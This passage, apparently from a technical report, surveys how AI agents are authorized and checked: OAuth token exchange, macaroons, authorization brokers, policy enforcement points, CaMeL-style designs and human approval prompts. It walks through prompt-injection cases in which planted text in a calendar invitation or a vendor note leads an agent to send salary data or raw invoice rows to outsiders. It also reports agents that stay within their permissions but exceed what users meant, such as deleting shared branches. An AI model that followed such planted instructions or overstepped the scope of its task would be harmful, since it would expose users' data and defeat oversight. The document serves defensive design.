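Signatures make the records harder to forge, but a signature proves only that someone with a certain key approved something. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof of intent, which would show that the person understood and wanted the specific result. A signature can't prove intent in this sense when a person approves a general goal and agents work out the details.

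### Token exchange

One way to preserve the names is to write them into the token. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines *token exchange*, the OAuth standard for trading one token for another. A program that wants a new token can send the authorization server two existing ones. The *subject token* represents the party on whose behalf the program is asking, and the *actor token* represents the party that will act.

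For Ruth's claim, the assistant could send the payments agent a token that names Tomas as the subject and the assistant as the actor. The payments agent would present it to the authorization server together with a token for its own identity. The server would check both and issue a new token for the payment service. In simplified form, the new token would contain:

```
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
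  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "sub": "tomas",
  "scope": "create-payment",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "expense-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the service that may accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The top-level "sub" field names Tomas as the subject. The outer "act" field names the current actor, the payments agent, and the inner one names the assistant, which acted before it. Authority has therefore passed from Tomas to the assistant, and then to the payments agent. The authorization server writes and signs these fields, so neither agent can change them without invalidating the signature.

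The actor token is optional. If the payments agent sends only the subject token, the new token names only Tomas, so it can't express delegation, and the payment service treats its holder as Tomas. Jones and colleagues call this *impersonation*, although the authorization server permits it and can limit the token to certain actions, a short period or a single use. As with an impostor who has no permission, the payment service's log doesn't show that an agent acted. Sending an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties.

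Even the full two-hop token has several limits:

- **The amount is missing.** The scope allows payments in general, so the payments agent could still pay €480. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add structured details such as a maximum amount, but the payment service has to understand and enforce them.
- **The new token may be as broad as the old one.** The standard lets the server issue a narrower token but does not require it.
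- **Earlier actors don't affect access.** The payment service may consider only the subject and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. The assistant's name is there for information, so a rule against requests that came through the assistant would have to apply at the authorization server.
- **The tokens are not linked.** If Tomas withdraws his approval and the company revokes the first token, the second normally keeps working until it expires, unless the company has built its own way to pass the revocation on.

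The chain also depends on every agent making an exchange. If the assistant hands its own token to the payments agent and the service accepts it, the log will show the assistant as the actor.

### Tokens that can only become narrower

Some token designs make it impossible to widen authority during a handover. *Macaroons*, introduced in 2014, let any holder add a limit but don't let anyone remove one. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, or recover the key from the code.

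Suppose the payment service holds a secret key *k* and issues a token with the identifier *id*. The first limit, *L*₁, allows payments only to Ruth, and the second, *L*₂, allows at most €240. The codes are:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *L*₁)

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *L*₂)

The payment service computes *s*₀ and *s*₁ and gives the assistant *id*, *L*₁ and *s*₁. The assistant's software then adds the €240 limit by computing *s*₂, without contacting the service. The software gives the payments agent *id*, both limits and *s*₂, but keeps *s*₁.

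When the payments agent makes a request, the payment service repeats the calculation from its own key and checks that the result matches *s*₂. It then checks the request against both limits. To remove the €240 limit, the payments agent would need *s*₁, which it can't recover from *s*₂. If *P*₀ is the set of actions the original token allowed, the payments agent has:

*P*₂ = *P*₀ ∩ *L*₁ ∩ *L*₂

Each added limit can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. A related design, *Biscuit*, follows the same rule but uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding the secret used to create it.

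These tokens stop an agent from widening the authority it receives, but don't require it to narrow that authority before passing it on. If the assistant hands over *s*₁ without adding the second limit, the payments agent can pay Ruth any amount. Ordinary software should therefore add the limit from Tomas's recorded approval, because a model might omit it or follow a stranger's instructions instead. The service must also be able to check each limit. It can compare a payment with €240, but it can't evaluate "pay only the business part of the trip".

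In the invoice case, the safest time to add the read-only limit to the orchestrator's token is before the orchestrator opens the inbox. The orchestrator would then have no payment authority to pass on, whatever the stranger wrote. But the limit has no effect if the finance sub-agent has its own standing payment credential, because it can use that instead of the authority it receives.

### Four frameworks and eight requirements

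In August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether common software for building agents provides such protection. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and asked whether the agent could still exceed the authority it had received. They derived eight requirements. The table applies these to the expense example, and its last column gives their rating of MCP's authorization rules.

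| Requirement | In the expense example | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | The payment leads back to Tomas's approval | Partial |
| Narrowing at each handover | The payments agent can't exceed the assistant's authority | No |
| Sender-constrained credentials | A copied token doesn't work for the contractor | Partial |
| Short lifetimes | The payment token soon expires | Yes |
| Key rotation | The system regularly replaces the agents' keys | Partial |
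| Revocation that spreads | Canceling the approval also stops the payments agent | Partial |
| Tamper-evident audit | The log shows the whole chain and reveals changes | No |
| Enforcement outside the model | Ordinary software decides whether to pay | Partial |

The other three frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) met none of the requirements by default. All three were vulnerable to the four threats in the study: confused deputies, stolen tokens, privilege escalation and compromised sub-agents. MCP was vulnerable to three of these but partly protected against stolen tokens, because each of its tokens works only at a named server.

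Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, to test the permissions rather than the model's judgment. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools. For MCP, they read the specification of July 28, 2026. The findings therefore describe particular versions and their default settings, and don't show how often companies leave those defaults in place. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

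The ratings for MCP need some caution because a second table in the paper contradicts the first on key rotation, revocation and audit. The second table, which compares nine standards, lists key rotation and revocation as outside what MCP can provide and gives it partial credit for audit. In both tables, MCP has no way to narrow authority between agents, which matters most for the invoice case.

### The broker experiment

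Dantuluri and Sundi then built an *authorization broker*, a program that sits between agents and tools. It consists of about 160 lines of Python and works as follows:

1. Each agent proves its workload identity to the broker.
2. The broker issues a first token that represents what a signed-in person has authorized.
3. When an agent hands over part of a task, the broker issues a new token for the receiving agent. The token is short-lived, covers only that part, and works only with that agent's identity.
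4. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and its limits and adds the delegation chain to a log.
5. If someone revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token that came from it.

The broker was compared with a modeled system in which all agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides what to allow. All four threats succeeded against that system, and the broker blocked them all. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a limit or using a token whose parent had been revoked. It rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, although random guesses should fail against any sound signature. The 11 deliberate attacks are better evidence because they target mistakes a programmer might make.

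The main experiment measured how much damage a compromised sub-agent could do. The simulated company had 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. With the shared token, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 in each of 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, compared with an average of 1.5 under the broker.

These numbers follow largely from how Dantuluri and Sundi set up the simulation. The shared token gave the sub-agent access to everything, while the 1.5 actions were exactly what the scenarios had delegated to it. A company with larger tasks or narrower shared tokens would see a smaller difference. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore emphasize how each figure grows more than the size of the reduction. If the company doubled its tools and resources, the sub-agent's reach would grow under the shared token but stay the same under the broker.

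The simulation also assumed that someone could specify each sub-task exactly. That is realistic for a payment to Ruth of at most €240. But if the task is to find whatever might explain a drop in sales, the orchestrator may not know in advance which files a sub-agent needs. Tight permissions would then block legitimate work, but loosening them would let an attacker reach more. The experiment used no live model or real tasks, so it didn't measure how often the broker would block legitimate work.

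An attacker who misleads an agent can still do whatever the agent's grant permits, as with Ganesan's Agent Authenticator. The broker blocked the confused deputy attack in the test because the attacker wanted something outside the delegated task.

One attack on the broker succeeded, in which the attacker used a stolen token and could also present the victim's workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their design assumes attackers can't do this, because the broker can only be as reliable as the system that identifies each program. They also assume that nobody has compromised the broker itself, which issues every token.

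The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop, far less time than a model takes to respond. A company would probably run it as a separate service, so network delays and maintenance would be a bigger burden than the check itself. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, so other researchers can check the reasoning and rebuild the design but can't rerun the original experiment.

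### Standards for agent delegation

Dantuluri and Sundi found that no existing standard meets all eight requirements, and none combines narrowed authority, a bound identity and a short lifetime in one token at every handover. Work on agent delegation has mostly tried to combine older standards instead of replacing them.

In 2025, South and colleagues proposed a framework for authenticated delegation. According to Surapani and colleagues, it requires delegation to an agent to be authenticated, authorized and auditable. It would also translate permissions that people express in ordinary language into access rules they can review. That would address the problem with "summarize" if the translation is accurate and the user catches any errors.

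The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the widely used sign-in standard OpenID Connect, announced a paper by a group of identity specialists in *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025). The specialists want agents to stop impersonating users and to act under delegated authority that identifies both the user and the agent. They also warn that if each vendor develops its own identity system, developers will have to build a separate connection to each one and deal with its particular weaknesses. Otsuka and colleagues object that one method the paper relies on, asking a person for consent through a separate channel, can't keep pace with autonomous agents.

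*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, explains how to apply existing standards for workload identity and OAuth to agents, and defines no new protocol. It began as its authors' own proposal, and Surapani and colleagues still listed it that way in mid-August. By September 9, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted it and replaced it with a working-group draft. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved the contents.

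Another IETF draft, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (2026), is for companies whose employees sign in to many applications through one identity provider. An application presents proof of the employee's identity to the provider, which helps it get an access token for another company's service that already trusts the provider for sign-in. An assistant could use this to reach an outside travel service on Ruth's behalf. But the method covers the connection between the application and the service, so it doesn't by itself limit what the assistant's sub-agents do with the access.

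*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the narrower problem that no standard defines how to use the existing "act" field consistently across token types. One service might therefore record the payments agent as the actor, while another ignores the field.

In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is considering a project to demonstrate how companies can apply such standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined the idea in February. NIST (2026) invited comments on how to identify and authorize agents, audit their actions and limit prompt injection. A conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration as planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software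 and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), has a summary of the comments but still calls the project "potential".

| Work | Latest known status | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Published standard | Whether each exchange narrows authority |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Published standard | A shared vocabulary for describing tasks |
| South and colleagues' framework | Research proposal, 2025 | Adoption by services |
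| OpenID Foundation's paper | Guidance, October 2025 | Detailed rules that developers can implement |
| IETF agent authentication | Working-group draft, September 2026 | Final text and approval |
| IETF identity-assertion grant | Working-group draft, May 2026 | Limits on later handovers between agents |
| McGuinness's actor profile | Individual draft, April 2026 | Adoption by a working group |
| NIST's project | Concept paper and comments | Whether a demonstration will follow |

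A single company can already combine several of these methods because it can run one authorization server and choose its token and log formats. Handovers between companies are much harder. Suppose the expense assistant asks a travel agency's agent to change Ruth's hotel booking, and that agent passes the job to a hotel's agent. The three companies may use different names for the same permission and keep separate logs, and each may verify only the agent that contacted it.

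Surapani and colleagues assessed an arrangement of this kind and found that it met none of the seven requirements in their review, which include traceable delegation, narrowing and revocation. They constructed the example themselves because they found no documented system to examine. If Ruth's company revoked the assistant's token after she canceled the trip, the hotel's agent might never receive notice of the revocation and could still charge for the new booking.

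## Checking each tool call outside the model

A narrow token protects Ruth's company only if a program checks each request against the token's limits before the request is carried out. The agent's own model is a poor choice for this check because the emails, invoices and web pages it reads may have misled it. If a stranger's message has led the model to request a payment, it has probably also led the model to treat the payment as allowed.

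Surapani and colleagues accept that training reduces how often models propose unauthorized actions. But a trained model still sometimes breaks the rules, nobody can verify its behavior on every possible input, and it leaves no record of a policy decision. Training also rewards a measurable proxy for what the designers want, and agents sometimes satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. Surapani and colleagues would therefore use training as a first filter and leave the final decision to a *policy enforcement point*, a component outside the model. It receives each call after the model writes it and before any tool runs, and it can allow the call, refuse it, change it, or hold it until a person approves.

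The user's consent at the start can't replace this check because the user gives it before the agent makes the call. Logs can't replace it either, because they can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

### One refused call

Surapani and colleagues work through an example in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction for the assistant to send the user's salary information to an outside address.

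1. The system turns the user's request into a task record, which permits reading this week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The assistant asks for the list of meetings. The enforcement point allows this because it fits the task.
3. The calendar returns the invitations, and the software labels their text as untrusted.
4. The model follows the planted line and asks the personnel system for the user's salary. The enforcement point refuses, because that system is outside the task and the request stems from untrusted text.
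5. The model tries to email the outside address. The enforcement point refuses again and records its decision.

| Question | Entry in the audit record |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The user, through the operator's assistant |
| For which task? | Summarize this week's meetings |
| Which tool? | Send an email |
| Which arguments? | An outside recipient; sensitive text removed |
| What influenced the call? | A calendar invitation, labeled untrusted |
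| Which rule applied? | The task gives no permission to send, and untrusted text may not trigger an outside message |
| Result | Refused |

Each record is cryptographically linked to the one before it, so later changes are detectable. The user can review the refusal and then confirm it, approve the call once, or approve a narrower version of it. Neither refusal depended on detecting that the planted line was malicious.

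If the user had also asked the assistant to email the summary to a colleague, the email tool would be part of the task. An enforcement point that checks only the tool's name would have to treat both emails alike, so it would either allow the salary email or block the summary too. One that checks arguments could compare each recipient with the colleague's address and refuse only the salary email. Some arguments are harder to check than a recipient. For example, the body of a correctly addressed email might contain customer data from a different task.

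### Where to put the check

| Location | What it can check | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool names and arguments | The state of the files or accounts involved |
| In the software that runs the agents | The task, earlier calls and sub-agents | Control over calls that don't pass through it |
| In a wrapper around each tool | Arguments, such as a recipient | The text that led to the call |
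| At a gateway or tool server | The token and the resource | Usually the task |
| Around the machine, as a sandbox | Access to files, programs and networks | The purpose of an email or payment |
| At the final service | Every request that reaches the service | Often everything except who holds the credential |

A check near the model can use more information about the task, but a check near the resource gives more control. In the calendar example, only the software that runs the agents can connect the email with the invitation, but only the email service can refuse every improper request, including requests that bypass that software. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several layers.

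Each layer of checking adds time. The broker in Dantuluri and Sundi's experiment needed only microseconds per decision, but it compared calls with exact limits that someone had already set. Surapani and colleagues estimate that fuller reasoning about the task, the delegation chain and the origin of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and a session can contain hundreds of calls.

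### Seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and derived seven requirements for authorizing agents. They rated how well ten families of existing mechanisms, such as OAuth, sandboxes and capabilities, cover each requirement. In their example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and a sub-agent finds one for $847, within a limit of $1,500.

| Requirement | In the flight booking | Best rating of any mechanism |
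|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The payment service can verify the sub-agent and whom it acts for | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | The sub-agent's authority names this booking and its limits | Substantial |
| Narrowing at each handover | The sub-agent can't spend over $1,500 or choose another city | Complete |
| Limits on combined effects | A single payment carries little risk of this kind | Partial |
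| Authority that ends with the task | If the user cancels, the sub-agent can no longer pay | Substantial |
| Enforcement at each call | An independent check covers the amount, destination and card | Complete |
| Tamper-resistant audit | The user can trace the charge back to the original request | Substantial |

"Complete" applies only within a mechanism's scope. For example, a sandbox can control all access to a machine's files, but it can't check whether a payment fits the user's task. The ratings are also judgments by two of the paper's authors.

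Limits on combined effects are the only area where no mechanism rates above partial. Surapani and colleagues also found no such limit in any of the three complete setups they assessed: MCP with OAuth, Amazon Bedrock Agents and a workflow between two companies. Companies can already narrow authority at each handover by adopting tokens such as macaroons, but no one has yet invented a suitable mechanism for limiting combined effects.

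### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

Suppose the payments agent may pay up to €500 at a time, for a project with a budget of €2,000. It makes six payments of €400. Each one passes the check, but together they come to €2,400. In general, every payment *x*ᵢ can satisfy *x*ᵢ ≤ *L* while the total breaks the budget *B*:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ > *B*

Software can prevent an agent from overspending across several tool calls by keeping a running total. Information is harder to limit because there is no sum to compare with a budget. An assistant that combines someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone.

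*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case between these two. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to email that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool and approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. Only tracing the attachment back to the raw rows reveals the violation.

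Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps track of this connection. If an agent writes a file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor records its ancestry, *A*, so that:

*A*(*z*′) ⊇ *A*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*z*ₖ)

The new file inherits the origins of everything the agent used to make it, even if the agent copied very little. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares these origins with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The tested version blocked the agent from sending the file if the result was "violation" or "unknown".

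In tests with two small models, the monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the monitor, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The median check took 24 milliseconds. In a separate set of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor detected 69 with its record of those steps and only 16 without it.

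The scenarios were scripted, and the monitor depends on complete records of what the agent did. With partial records, it detected only 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking every "unknown" case reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. The monitor also needs a restriction to check the agent's actions against, so it can enforce "summary totals only" but would not stop an assistant from inferring a relationship that the user never thought to mention.

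### CaMeL and its successors

Hossain and colleagues' monitor judges an action after the model has chosen it. Another approach prevents untrusted text from influencing the choice. Siu and colleagues explain why this influence is hard to detect afterwards: nothing records which input caused an action, so a defense has to infer it from the workings of a neural network. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids the problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans. It builds on a design with two models that Willison proposed in 2023. For the office assistant, it would work as follows:

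1. A *planning model* reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that finds the budget, looks up the accountant's address and sends the file.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the contents of files and messages in variables that the planning model never reads.
3. If the program needs a detail from a document, such as a date, a separate *quarantined model* extracts it. This model has no tools.
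4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. It checks these labels against security policies before each tool call.

A planted line in the budget file can't add a second email, because the program is already written when the file is read. The line might still affect a value the program uses, so CaMeL also needs the labels and policies. Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs.

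Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this protection can fail between agents, even when each runs CaMeL. One agent may put untrusted data into its written instruction to another, and the second agent's planning model then treats the data as part of the user's request. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

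CaMeLoT keeps the advance plan and adds temporal logic, a way to state rules about the order of events, so software can verify a plan before running it. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent choose each step as it works and checks every call just before it runs. It compares the call's effects with permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request, and it traces whether private or untrusted data could reach a harmful action.

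| System | Successful attacks | Effect on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2%, compared with 12.9% undefended | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | A further 3.2 points fewer completed |
| PACE | 0% to 8.1%, compared with 48% to 100% undefended | Up to 2.9 points fewer completed |

The PACE results come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable with the other two rows. Peters-Gill and colleagues averaged five models and measured task completion on a separate benchmark. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered task completion by 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one point more. They configured no security policies, so their results measure the benefit of separating plans from data without the label checks. Developers also have to describe exactly what each tool returns, because the planning model writes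 its program before it receives any results.

The PACE attack figures cover the most successful group of attacks against each of three models on AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks with planted instructions. An automated search for new attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it, though 30 cases are too few to rule out a success rate of up to about 11%. The tested version of PACE could restore some calls that one of its checks had blocked. PACE's full guarantees apply to a stricter version.

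### Can rules cover open-ended work?

Critics object that nobody can write rules in advance for an open-ended task, and that strict rules make an agent useless. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 tasks in which an agent has to change its plan as it learns more, which only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require. The agent also has to follow some helpful instructions from third parties, such as a login prompt on a checkout page.

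Without a defense, three commercial models completed between 52% and 60% of the 60 tasks. With CaMeL, no model completed any of them. With Progent, which updates an agent's tool permissions during a task, the three models completed 7% to 25%. With DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can approve some departures from it, they completed 30% to 37%.

The objection is therefore right about plans that can't change, but weaker against systems that make their decisions at the time of each call. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, agents using PACE completed 61% to 74% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 63% to 75% without a defense and 0% to 4% with CaMeL. But in a smaller matched comparison, PACE cut completion from 67% to 33%, so its effect on task completion in open-ended work remains uncertain.

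The agents in AgentDyn were also instructed to finish without asking the user for confirmation. This makes automatic defenses easier to compare, but a real assistant could ask a person to permit an unforeseen step. Some of the lost tasks might then succeed, at least with defenses that allow the plan to change. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) makes a related criticism of CaMeL, calling its built-in split between two models a rigid design choice.

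Someone also has to turn the user's request into rules. A model could do this, but Surapani and colleagues warn that if the model that needs limits also writes them, text that misleads the model could widen the model's permissions. A person could review the limits the model proposes, or a company could prepare templates for common tasks.

People don't necessarily write better rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared policies that users wrote in advance with case-by-case approval. In the initial sample of 94 people, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. Only 16 people were in the policy group, so the true difference could be about 10 to 40 points.

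### What people approve

A person can decide cases that the rules did not foresee, but a prompt that contains only "Allow this action?" doesn't show what authority the person is granting. Surapani and colleagues want the prompt to show the operation, its destination and arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of the task. It should also let the person approve once, edit or narrow the request, or refuse. Hossain and colleagues add the user's original restriction, word for word, and a statement of the action's combined effect.

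An approval should cover one exact action. If Tomas approves a payment of €240 to Ruth, the software should store the amount and account number he saw and compare them with the payment before it goes out. If either has changed, the software should ask him again. Otherwise, the record would show his approval for a payment he never saw. An "always allow payments" button has a similar problem, because it turns a decision about Ruth's claim into one about every later claim.

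Better approval prompts seem to help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw a full chronological log approved 32.5%, and those who saw the same facts organized around the consequence approved 24.2%. The gap between the last two groups could be due to chance, so most of the benefit came from having the information. Compared with the short description, the consequence view doubled the median decision time to 33 seconds, and approvals of safe requests were slightly lower, at 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

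In ordinary use, unsafe requests are much rarer and people see many more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with automatic checks.

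Other studies find that human review is weak. Under case-by-case approval, participants in the study of user-written policies approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not explain what a command would do; some involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A product that learns from these approvals could therefore grant permissions its user never wanted to give.

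These findings are a reason to use fewer approval prompts. Surapani and colleagues would let agents make low-risk reads with narrow tokens, have servers check medium-risk actions, and require fresh approval for payments, deletions, outside messages and changes to permissions. People may also pay more attention to a plan than to individual commands. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, though they may have had reasons unrelated to safety.

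### Permitted actions that the user did not want

Anthropic replaces most permission prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's tool calls. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent's arguments and instructions planted in files therefore can't influence it directly. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers.

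The reviewer did less well in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as permission for it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit an agent to overwrite the change's history. Because the reviewer is also a model and can make such mistakes, a company still needs fixed rules for actions it never wants to allow.

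Fixed rules can't determine what the user meant either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the scope of the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Unlike the PocketOS deletion, this attempt did not require a credential meant for another purpose.

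The office assistant that emails the budget to the company's previous accountant makes the same kind of mistake, and the employee might approve the message without noticing the name. A short delay before sending would give the employee time to cancel, and the audit record would later show that the address came from an outdated entry in the address book.
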